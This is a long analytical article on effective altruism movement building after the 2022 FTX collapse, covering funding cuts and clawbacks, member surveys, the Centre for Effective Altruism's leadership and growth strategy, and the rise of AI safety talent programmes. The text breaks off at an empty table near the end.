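# Effective altruism movement building after the 2022 FTX collapse: cutbacks, criticism and the turn to AI talent programs

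## How the FTX collapse changed funding, trust and participation

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord co-founded it in Oxford around 2010. Its members put most of their effort into global poverty and health, farmed animal welfare, and preventing catastrophes that could end or permanently damage human civilisation, such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. Those who prioritise preventing catastrophes often do so to protect the very long-run future, an outlook called longtermism. The movement's largest funder also classifies much of its spending on EA's own growth as longtermist.

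That spending pays for community building, which means recruiting, teaching, connecting and keeping people involved through student groups, courses, conferences and online forums. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum and supports local and university groups. In 2022 CEA was a project of its legal parent, Effective Ventures, which also housed 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

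*The Concentric Circles model*, by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), sorts people into six levels by how involved they are. The outermost is an audience that has not yet met the ideas but might like them. Followers have spent a couple of hours on EA, perhaps by joining the newsletter, and participants a couple of days. Contributors have spent weeks or months, and may have taken the Giving What We Can pledge or gone to an EA Global. The core have built careers around EA, and a few of them lead its organisations. *The funnel model*, also by CEA, turns the circles into stages and matches programmes to the steps between them, with the newsletter and local groups near the top and EA Global further down. This engagement funnel measures only involvement. CEA gives the example of Bill Gates, who is not in the movement's core although he has done more good than nearly everyone in the movement.

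Before 2016, the money for effective altruism movement building came mostly from individual donors, and volunteers did much of the work. Then Open Philanthropy began funding it. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By mid-2023, its longtermist team had directed about 55% of the roughly $290 million in known movement-building grants since 2012. Movement building normally depended on this one funder, although for a few months in 2022 FTX seemed to be a second.

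### The Future Fund and the money that went back

The second funder was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fortune once exceeded $22 billion. He told journalists he had gone into finance only to give the money away. In February 2022, the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, its grantmaking arm for long-term risks. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By 1 September, the fund had awarded $160 million.

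The Future Fund was deliberately fast. According to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), it gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their picks within 72 hours. It also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications, and accepted 69 of them. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The largest category by money was effective altruism itself, with $34 million, compared with $20 million for AI.

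Lists of the Future Fund's spending on the movement usually start with its grants of $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $13.9 million to CEA. The CEA grant fits that category, but the Longview grant mostly doesn't, since Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and his colleagues described it as money for Longview to pass on to research on global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist work. Kahn pointed out that Longview listed Beckstead as an adviser, along with MacAskill, who also advised the Future Fund.

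Funding for movement building, broadly defined, rose from $51 million in 2021 to $141 million in 2022 across all known sources. The FTX Future Fund gave about $43 million of the 2022 total, or about 30%, which accounts for slightly less than half of the increase. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team also nearly doubled its own grants that year.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's team resigned as the exchange collapsed. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* gives the date as Thursday 10 November (Reynolds, 2022), while *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* gives it as the 11th (Howcroft, 2023). Beckstead and colleagues wrote in their resignation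 statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. The figure comes from one anonymous source, but no better one seems to exist. Individual cases are easier to establish. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund had not yet paid. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, Howcroft reported, and he left the next day.

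Grantees who had already received FTX money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover payments that the bankrupt company made in the 90 days before it filed. The estate can also try to recover transfers made in the two years before filing if they were meant to hinder creditors, though that is harder to prove. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who didn't. A bankruptcy lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen grantees holding between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. He said that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand and that many would wait. Waiting meant leaving the money unspent, as the health charity 1Day Sooner told Bloomberg News it was doing with a $350,000 grant.

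CEA's parent, Effective Ventures, made the largest repayment of any of the movement's central institutions. Its British and American charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, according to its *EV updates*, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves $22.54 million for the American one. The estate gave up on recovering about $2.7 million more that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019.

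Both charities were also investigated. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published that conclusion but withheld the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders mostly cannot check it. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an inquiry in December 2022. It concluded that the British trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money, but it criticised the charity's earlier handling of conflicts of interest. Two trustees held roles at the FTX Foundation or the Future Fund, and until October 2022 the charity had not required new trustees to disclose conflicts. The Commission found no sign that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests. After the settlement, Effective Ventures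 announced that it would break up and turn CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects into independent organisations.

### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

After the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder for its grantees to turn to. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days it paused most new longtermist commitments, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and pandemics, and EA community growth. It would still honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants, mostly small ones that looked sure to pass. Open Philanthropy said it had to raise its funding bar because former FTX grantees would now compete for its money, its own capital had shrunk with the stock market (Meta's share price in particular), and the longtermist community was growing.

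A funding bar is, in theory, the minimum expected value per dollar that a grant must reach. Setting one properly would require estimating the value of every current grant opportunity and of future ones not yet proposed. Open Philanthropy had seen several attempts at this but didn't trust any of them enough to act on it, so it set its bar by working backwards from a budget.

Open Philanthropy staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could keep only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant, since the first million dollars to a project may do far more than the next million. Next they calculated the yearly spending that would use up the available capital over 20 to 50 years, assuming longtermist work would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's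 money. Then they divided the ranked list into tiers and looked at what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They decided to fund tier 4 and above, and tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months would have ranked in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. Open Philanthropy gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed the new bar. It also expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise.

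A funder can raise its bar and still spend as much as before if enough new applicants pass. Suppose it made $100 million of grants under the old bar, and $55 million of them would pass the new one. With the same applicants, spending would fall to $55 million. But applications have grown, because groups that relied on FTX money now apply to this funder and the field is bigger. If $45 million of the new applications pass, the funder spends $100 million again, though many of its old grantees get nothing. The 55% figure measures how much more selective the funder became. It is a poor guide to the budget and can't be used to estimate a particular applicant's chances, since the bar referred to specific past grants whose ranking outsiders could not see.

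Funding for community building did worse than the forecast for longtermist grants as a whole. CEARCH, a research group that advises donors, tracks what EA calls "meta" funding, which is money for improving the movement's ability to do good through work such as recruitment, training, fundraising and research into priorities. It put this funding at $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. CEARCH excluded FTX's grants, reasoning that clawbacks had made them more like loans, so the 39% fall in 2023 does not reflect the loss of the Future Fund. The swing came largely from Open Philanthropy, whose grants for building capacity on catastrophic risks tripled in 2022 and then fell to twice the 2021 level. Although that was still healthy growth since 2021, it could easily have felt like a crash to an organisation that had hired on a 2022 budget.

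Tighter funding also affected local groups. Organisers in Berlin had already run a hiring round for a paid community manager when CEA decided not to fund the post. A former organiser believed that CEA had reduced its support for city groups after reports of sexual harassment in the movement. CEA denied this, said it had never guaranteed the money, and attributed the decision to tighter funding after FTX collapsed.

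A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that meta grants in 2024 were still 21% below their 2022 level. The post originally described a steady decline in EA grantmaking of all kinds, but its author withdrew that claim after adding more funders to the count.

### What members and outsiders thought

Moskovitz, once again the movement's only very large donor, tweeted that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it. MacAskill replied to critics that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned EA's principles. This loud quarrel over blame is poor evidence of what ordinary members thought.

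Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, surveyed EA community members with CEA in December 2022. The FTX crisis had lowered respondents' satisfaction with the community by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. Among respondents, 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA.

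Community members disagreed about whether a one-point drop in average satisfaction was large. One of the survey's authors saw a fairly limited loss of morale, and CEA's interim managing director wrote the following June that sentiment had not changed very much overall. Other members thought this far too relaxed. They argued that people who would rate the community 3 out of 10 leave and stop answering its surveys, so averages tend to fall between 7 and 9.5, and one point is a large part of that range. The individual answers give these critics some support. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction for both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower rating for the later period and 4% gave a higher one, but two thirds of the lower ratings had dropped by only one point.

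Few people outside the movement seemed to connect EA with FTX. Rethink Priorities surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023, and of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, or 18 if oblique references are included. In a survey of the American public in early 2023, about 99% of those who had heard of EA did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to EA remained positive. Among the few who knew of both, opinion of EA was about 1.5 standard deviations lower, a very large but very uncertain difference.

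Obscurity protected EA's reputation. That protection was weaker in the narrow circles from which EA recruits, such as Bay Area technology workers and machine learning researchers, where people were much more likely to know of both EA and FTX. The students' answers are also weak evidence, because they were asked what EA meant and where they had heard of it, and a student could answer both questions without mentioning that FTX had made them think much less of EA.

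Rethink Priorities surveyed the community again from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 and got 398 responses. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 at the end of 2022. But respondents remembered feeling worse just after the collapse than they did at the time of the new survey, and worse than they had reported in late 2022. Faulty memory could explain this, but Rethink Priorities thought it plausible that satisfaction had reached its lowest point after December 2022, as more details emerged, and had since partly recovered. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had slipped further, and 41% of respondents agreed that EA had a leadership vacuum, while 22% disagreed.

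FTX had by then become one grievance among several. Of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named it as a very important one, fewer than the 22% who named the movement's choice of causes. Thirty-one percent of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. In response to another question, 39% said they were less engaged than a year before and 29% said they were more engaged. The true figures were probably worse, since people who had left the movement were unlikely to take the survey. If nearly a third of those still involved avoid the name, fewer newcomers hear it, and recruitment can suffer even where the public has no opinion about FTX.

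### Fewer pledges, fewer subscribers

CEA and EA Funds, which runs pooled donation funds, publish running counts of participation. By October 2023, these counts covered most of the first year after the bankruptcy. Many of the trends changed at the same time as one another.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers, net change per month | +289 (June 2020 to early November 2022) | −153 (December 2022 to early September 2023) |
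| New Giving What We Can pledges per month | 2022 level | about 70% lower in 2023 |
| Donors to EA Funds, compared with a year earlier | up every month since 2017 | down about 10% in early 2023, about 20% by September |
| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36% (average of the previous five years) | 6% (2022) |
| Logged-in Forum users, compared with a year earlier | +143% (October 2022) | roughly flat (August 2023) |

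The newsletter went from gaining 289 subscribers a month to losing 153, a swing of 442 a month. Over the nine months from December to the start of September, that adds up to nearly 4,000 fewer subscribers than if the old trend had continued.

The monthly gain of 289 subscribers before the collapse and the monthly loss of 153 after it are both net figures, new subscribers minus departing ones. Suppose that 500 people joined and 211 left each month before the collapse. The later loss of 153 could come from disgusted readers leaving, with 500 people still joining but 653 leaving. It could also come from a cut to advertising, with 211 people still leaving but only 58 joining. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate counts of arrivals and departures, which the public dashboard did not include. Similarly, fewer pledges could mean that people think less of EA or that fewer people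 heard about pledging.

Comparing 2023 with 2022 also overstates the effect of the collapse, because some of the fall would have happened anyway. MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism, with heavy publicity in August 2022, and monthly visits to the main EA website rose from 10,000–20,000 to about 50,000 by October. January's drop of about 80% in pledges may partly reflect the absence of a new-year pledge drive.

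The December donor figure is the best evidence that reputation mattered. Giving usually surges at the end of the year, but in 2022 the surge nearly vanished within weeks of the bankruptcy, probably too soon for cuts in outreach to have had much effect. Lower share prices may have contributed, but they had been falling for most of the year, and the number of donors had kept growing until December.

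Some indicators held up. Attendance at EA Global London was higher in 2023 than in 2022. The Bay Area conference shrank, but it had changed venue and month and offered less travel funding. Use of the Forum fell back to roughly its spring 2022 level, which was still high by earlier standards. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's biggest sources of new people, wrote in April 2023 that the organisation's metrics seemed unaffected so far. Fuller figures it released later that year also showed no large effect. If reputational damage alone explained the wider decline, it should have hurt 80,000 Hours too, unless people looking for careers advice paid little attention to who was giving it. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported growth of 20–25% at every tier of its funnel in 2025, after moderate falls in the two years before.

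## The Centre for Effective Altruism's new leadership and "principles-first" strategy

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) spent most of 2023 without a permanent head. Max Dalton, its executive director, resigned on 16 February. He explained in CEA's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023) that since November 2022 his job had changed from building a team, which he loved, to handling journalists, stakeholders and lawyers at unpredictable hours. He also said he had come close to a mental health crisis. He wanted to step down at once, so his colleague Ben West kept CEA running until the boards of Effective Ventures, CEA's legal parent, could choose an interim head. They chose West, and CEA announced his appointment on 4 April. West thought the permanent job needed someone who could commit to at least four years, and he wrote in *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director*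 (2023) that he didn't feel able to.

Dalton helped run the search for his successor, and the search committee was open to major changes at CEA. In *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel (2023) welcomed candidates who wanted to close programmes, concentrate on particular causes, build a mass movement or a more selective one, or change the organisation's name. An anonymous critic, Grumpy Squid, predicted in *Grumpy Squid's quick takes* that whoever got the job, CEA would remain a recruitment arm for the longtermist team at Open Philanthropy, where Claire Zabel led grantmaking to the EA community.

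The committee received more than 400 nominations, spoke to about 60 people and got over 25 applications, according to *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO* (2023). On 28 December 2023, CEA named Zachary Robinson as CEO. He was running the American half of Effective Ventures and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. A committee member later said that Robinson had been among its five or ten most promising candidates from the start. Some members worried about his independence from CEA's main funder, and from the AI company Anthropic, since he also sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He started in mid-February 2024.

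Robinson decided not to wind CEA down, break it up, rename it or turn it into an AI organisation, as Robinson and Oscar Howie, CEA's chief of staff, later explained in their strategy for 2025 and 2026. Renaming had some support inside the movement. *Two things that I think could make the community better* argued that the name leads people to hold CEA responsible for things that CEA doesn't consider its job. It also recommended moving the community health team, which deals with interpersonal problems across the movement, out of CEA so that members would trust the team more.

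### The case for principles

*CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) set out four principles that CEA would promote above any single cause. Scope sensitivity means giving weight to numbers, so saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten. Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, however distant or different they are, which in practice often means people in poor countries, animals and future generations. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money are limited, so doing good requires setting priorities. Some Forum users found this approach too vague to help them predict anything CEA would do.

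Robinson's main argument is that a campaign about one cause may never catch the attention of people who start by asking how to do good with a career or a donation. He was one of them. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, without success. He then joined Open Philanthropy because he liked its approach to giving, and worked on global health and farmed animals. He saw AI safety as a delusion of privileged technology workers until long conversations with people who shared his principles changed his mind.

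He also argued that a community built on principles can change direction when the evidence changes. He doubts that a group devoted only to AI safety would cope as well with a new problem, such as the possible sentience of digital minds. People in different causes can also learn from each other. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on getting companies to adopt voluntary standards.

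Robinson cited a 2019 survey to show that people in EA do change their minds. In it, 42% of respondents said they had favoured a different cause when they joined. The figure doesn't show why they changed, because someone who reasoned their way to a new cause would give the same answer as someone who gradually adopted whatever cause their new friends worked on.

Robinson conceded that complaints about diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest had merit. He also acknowledged that in a large, connected community, misconduct by someone in AI safety can hurt animal campaigners, and that the principles can push some people into unhealthy dedication. He accepted, too, that one cause might matter so much more than the rest that working on it directly would be better.

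He argued that the movement should both promote EA principles and do cause-specific field-building, which means recruiting and training people for one problem without asking them to join EA. He said CEA was well suited to promoting principles, not that this was better than field-building. His position is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much money each approach should get, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

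### Principles in practice

CEA's conferences leaned heavily towards reducing existential risk. At the EA Global events of 2023, this was the subject of about 43% of the content on the three main stages, compared with 14% for global health and development and 10% for animal welfare. The other 33% dealt with matters common to all causes, such as how to compare them. Workshops and meetups more often dealt with such shared questions, so the 43% somewhat overstates the events' overall focus on existential risk. The introductory course was more balanced, with three weeks built around global health and animal welfare and three around longtermism and AI.

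In early 2024 CEA devoted its whole Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. Its reasons included its funder's priorities, the kind of people who usually attended, and a wish to experiment with single-cause events. CEA dropped the theme the following year.

Most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team that builds capacity for work on catastrophic risks. Grumpy Squid estimated that Open Philanthropy's longtermist side gave CEA $30 million in general support between March 2022 and January 2023. The catastrophic-risk budget also covered part of the legal costs of leaving Effective Ventures, through the $460,000 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024). Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend the Open Philanthropy team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He said CEA had to show progress on the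 measures its funders cared about to get more funding, and he hoped to find a wider range of funders.

Robinson gave three reasons for CEA's emphasis on existential risk: its staff favour it, its main funder pays for it, and people who have thought hard about comparing causes recommend it. But these reasons are not independent, and may amount to little more than one. A commenter on the post pointed out that what CEA can get funded affects who wants to work there. The staff then decide which experts to listen to. Robinson had noticed a similar loop. CEA could use surveys of people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of movement leaders, to justify more focus on existential risk, then invite more people who work on it, and so find even stronger support for that focus in the next survey.

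The commenter wanted CEA to stop judging community builders by which causes their recruits choose. They didn't object to funders recruiting people to work on existential risk, but thought those funders should say so and not call the work general EA.

CEA's rules fit the "principles-first" label better than its emphasis does. CEA admits people from many causes to EA Global, and its moderators don't approve or reject Forum posts based on cause. But Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, and in November 2026 he told the news agency AFP that it still did, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

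### Team or customers

Some members wanted CEA to divide its attention between causes in proportion to the community's support for them in surveys. Robinson refused, partly because members have not all thought equally hard about the question. He also said that CEA's main goal is to improve the world, not to satisfy members, and that he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers".

Critics replied that conferences, local groups, the Forum and the community health team all do good by serving members. They compared CEA to a charity that gives cash to poor families, which also wants a better world but still has to ask whether it serves those families well. They added that CEA doesn't direct members as a manager directs a team, and that many wouldn't accept its authority if it tried. Robinson's defenders argued that CEA should put the idea first because it is the Centre for Effective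 Altruism, not the Centre for Effective Altruists.

A stronger objection is that CEA's power gives it a duty to members. It can run the movement's main conference and forum partly because members treat it as their representative, arguably on condition that it acts for them. How much it owes them depends on the programme. Someone who dislikes the speakers at EA Global can organise a rival conference, though few could match the budget. The duty is easier to defend for university groups, because most universities have room for only one EA group and students who dislike how CEA shapes theirs have no alternative.

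### Cuts, then stewardship

In November 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) expected a $3.6 million shortfall for 2024. During 2024 it cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, but also hired more than 20 people, adding to the 34 staff it had at the start of the year. It could do both because salaries were a fairly small part of its costs. Much of the saving came from EA Global, where the events team hired someone partly to help cut costs. Robinson and Howie wrote that CEA had deliberately put off trying to grow the movement that year.

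How much CEA spent in 2024 is unclear. If the $5.9 million cut was 24% of the previous year's spending, CEA spent about $24.6 million in 2023 and $18.7 million in 2024. But in early 2026 Robinson and Howie reported that spending had risen 7% in 2025 to $21.8 million, which implies about $20.4 million for 2024. Rounding can't explain the $1.7 million gap. Nor can the addition of EA Funds and an Oxford office to CEA's accounts in mid-2025, because spending without them rose 0.4% to $20.5 million, which also implies $20.4 million for 2024. Neither report explains the difference. If CEA did spend $20.4 million in 2024 and the 2023 total is right, the cut was closer to 17%.

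For 2025 and 2026, Robinson and Howie adopted a strategy they called stewardship. CEA, which had recently concentrated on providing infrastructure and support, would also take responsibility for the movement's size, reputation and funding. It would accept some friction with members if it thought the world would benefit. The strategy centred on what they described as the first concerted effort to grow EA since FTX collapsed.

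CEA merged with EA Funds on 1 July 2025 to help diversify the movement's funding. It took on four grantmaking funds, covering animal welfare, global health, the long-term future and the movement's own infrastructure. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. The other three mostly continued at a basic level until CEA could find full-time heads for them. The merger may broaden the funding available to other EA projects, but it does little to reduce CEA's own dependence on one funder, because donations to EA Funds mainly pay for grants to others.

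CEA and Giving What We Can also ran pledge drives at CEA's conferences. In the last three quarters of 2024, the drives produced 203 pledges, which Giving What We Can expected to bring in $9.8 million in lifetime donations. The 2025 drives produced 356 pledges, which CEA valued at $2.6 million. The 2025 estimate counts only giving that would not otherwise have happened, and treats a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. It is a much better guide to what the drives achieved, but it does not estimate CEA's share of the credit.

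The separation from Effective Ventures has gone slowly. CEA announced it in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, the month before Robinson started. By early 2026, CEA was the last project still inside Effective Ventures and aimed to leave in early to mid-2026. It is unclear whether it did. To prepare, CEA expanded its operations team from 5 people to 16 during 2025. Its total staff rose from 42 to 66, though 13 of the new arrivals had transferred from Effective Ventures or EA Funds. The communications team, which was supposed to repair EA's reputation, had planned to grow from one person to seven but ended the year with three.

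### What grew in 2025

Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, measured growth by counting the people at four stages of CEA's engagement funnel:

- People "exploring EA" have done at least one thing during the year, such as reading three pages of the main website or clicking a link in the newsletter.
- Those "actively involved" have gone further, perhaps by finishing a course or attending EAGx, a series of community-run conferences.
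- The "committing to impact" tier consists mainly of people who attended EA Global.
- People "actualizing impact" hold a job that CEA classifies as high-impact, using LinkedIn data, and took part in a CEA programme in the previous three years.

The first three tiers are cumulative, so someone who attends EA Global also counts as exploring and actively involved.

CEA had aimed for growth of 7.5–10% in each tier and reported 20–25%. The first tier grew from about 47,000 people to 58,000, the second from 8,000 to 10,000, the third from 3,900 to 4,900 and the last from 2,250 to 2,700. Results varied much more between programmes than between tiers.

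| People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Logged-in Forum users | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| People at online events | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| People at EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| People at EAGx and similar conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
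| People who finished an online course | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Graduates of introductory courses at pilot universities | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| People at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Highly engaged members at pilot universities | 36 | 84 | +133% |

The changes in the table are calculated from CEA's counts because several of its published percentages are wrong. CEA listed 209% for graduates at pilot universities and 233% for highly engaged members, apparently because it divided the new count by the old one without subtracting 100%. It listed 20% for EAGx, but the counts show 13%. The separate counts for the tiers do show growth of 20–26%.

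The growth in EA Global attendance is the most reliable result, because attendees are identifiable people who applied and turned up, and CEA says it did not lower its admissions bar. CEA attributes the growth to moving the East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails. The website figure is much less reliable. CEA doesn't know who most of the visitors are, so it has to guess how many it has already counted elsewhere. It also redesigned the site that year, which could change how many pages people view without making anyone more interested in EA. The number of EA Summits rose from three to nine, so more people could attend one.

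CEA denies that the growth came from higher spending. Costs fell 7% for the actively involved tier and rose 3% for the committing tier, while both tiers grew by about a quarter. But costs for the exploring tier rose 24%, or 59% including marketing and communications.

The model can't measure how much of this CEA caused, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it can. The tier for high-impact jobs comes closest to what CEA cares about and is also the hardest to interpret. About 30% of its growth came from people who already had such jobs and took part in a CEA programme for the first time. CEA thinks the tier also grew by about 20% in 2024, when CEA wasn't trying to grow and participation in most of its programmes was falling. That could be a delayed effect of earlier work, as CEA believes, or employers could have been creating more of these jobs and would have filled them anyway. Telling these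 apart would require comparing participants with similar people who hadn't been involved with CEA. The 2025 figure is also partly extrapolated, because CEA's supply of LinkedIn data broke down in November.

CEA aimed to grow by 10–15% in 2026, more than its target for 2025 but less than its actual growth that year, so that it could prepare for faster growth from 2027. Robinson told AFP in November that "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York, though the eNCA article gives no figure.

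### An insider's case against the funnel

Harri Besceli thinks CEA is wrong to make growth central to its strategy. He worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and was a fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund from 2025 to March 2026. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), he draws on his experience running CEA's grants to local groups. CEA judged those grants mainly by looking for members who had gone on to promising jobs, so organisers who gave careers advice had a reason to push people towards jobs CEA would recognise, whether or not those jobs suited them. Besceli now considers this a mistake, and he would be similarly wary of a university careers counsellor whose own job depended on students choosing particular careers.

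Besceli argues that the funnel rewards people for reaching the same conclusions as community builders, so how to do the most good is no longer treated as an open question. People who share the principles but doubt the usual answers feel less welcome and gradually leave. Recruiting harder makes this worse, because the easiest people to recruit are those who already agree.

He also thinks CEA has misunderstood the damage from FTX by treating it mainly as damage to EA's brand. Leaders of the movement had celebrated Bankman-Fried, so members had some reason to trust them less. Publicity can improve a brand, but regaining trust takes better governance and more openness. Surveys from the period fit this view fairly well. The American public barely connected EA with FTX, while members' trust in CEA was still declining a year after the collapse.

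His claim that EA is "dying" is less well supported. He relies largely on people he knows and on a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology. A commenter cited 2024 survey data in which overall satisfaction was stable and older members, though less satisfied, were no less likely than others to expect to stay. Those data predate the growth strategy, so they can't show whether it has done harm.

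Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, replied that a question helps no one unless people act on it, and that CEA needs metrics to see whether they do. She accepted that any metric can distort behaviour, and asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community's health. The philosopher Richard Chappell added that if EA does a lot of good, failing to grow is also very bad.

CEA says it won't lower important standards or dilute EA ideas to hit a target, and it checks what people do after attending its events. It also held off marketing its opportunities board, which lists openings such as jobs, because it didn't think the service was ready. These safeguards protect the quality of the programmes, but they don't remove the incentive Besceli describes. CEA still decides which jobs count as high-impact, and from 2027 its main growth goal will be to increase the number of people making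 contributions of that kind. Much depends on whether organisers' funding is still tied to their members' careers. Besceli suspects that it often is but says he doesn't know.

Sarah Cheng, in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), expressed some of the same doubts after running the Forum for about two years. Her team met all its 2025 growth targets while cutting staff time on the Forum from about five full-time equivalents to two. She thought it made sense to focus on putting ideas into practice if the movement was also good at working out what to do, but she wasn't convinced it was. She would rather have a smaller, healthier Forum than a larger one that resembles the rest of the internet. Based on conversations at CEA, she expects its strategy from 2027 to focus more on how the movement works out what does the most good.

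## The shift of money and recruits to AI-specific talent programs

While CEA tried to grow EA as a whole, other organisations recruited for a single field, AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. A student can now go from a free online course to a research job in that field without joining an EA group or accepting EA's principles.

The usual first step is a course. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Some graduates then attend a bootcamp. ML4Good runs camps of about nine days for around 20 people, and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course (ML4Good 2026). The next step is a full-time fellowship of about three months. Technical fellows do a research project under an experienced researcher, while policy fellows might go to GovAI,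 a research institute on AI governance. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* reports a record 74 fellows that year, split between London and Washington. The last step is a job at an AI company, a government institute or a non-profit, though some fellows start their own organisations.

A general EA group accepts nearly anyone who is curious and teaches them to compare problems. It succeeds if they stay involved, donate, or find high-impact work on any of those problems. An AI safety talent programme has already chosen its problem and looks for people who can work on it. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a large research fellowship, gives applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those on its empirical track may also take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Mentors then rank the applicants they want. MATS reports its success in jobs, papers and citations.

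### How the main funder changed its grantmaking

Open Philanthropy was considering AI-specific recruitment before FTX fell. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, March 2022) listed AI safety-focused work among several possible areas for future grants. The team, then called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), later became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes the renamed team's aim as increasing the number of people trying to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. By 2025 the team had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million.

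That total doesn't measure how much money moved from EA to AI, because Open Philanthropy refiled old grants under the new name. One example is *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects*, an $85,000 grant from July 2022. MATS also changed category. Its November 2022 grant came from the AI risk programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, but by June 2024 Open Philanthropy was funding MATS from its capacity building budget. Some of the apparent growth in AI training within that budget may therefore be spending that Open Philanthropy previously counted elsewhere.

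By March 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had a separate call for projects that build capacity to deal with "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The call covers training, events, groups and media, with an average grant of about $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's science faculty. EA's opportunities board also advertises it, as *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*. Coefficient Giving still funds EA, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists projects that strengthen the movement among those it supports.

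No public yearly series seems to separate grants for EA groups from grants for AI training. The closest figures cover different periods and different kinds of work.

| Purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
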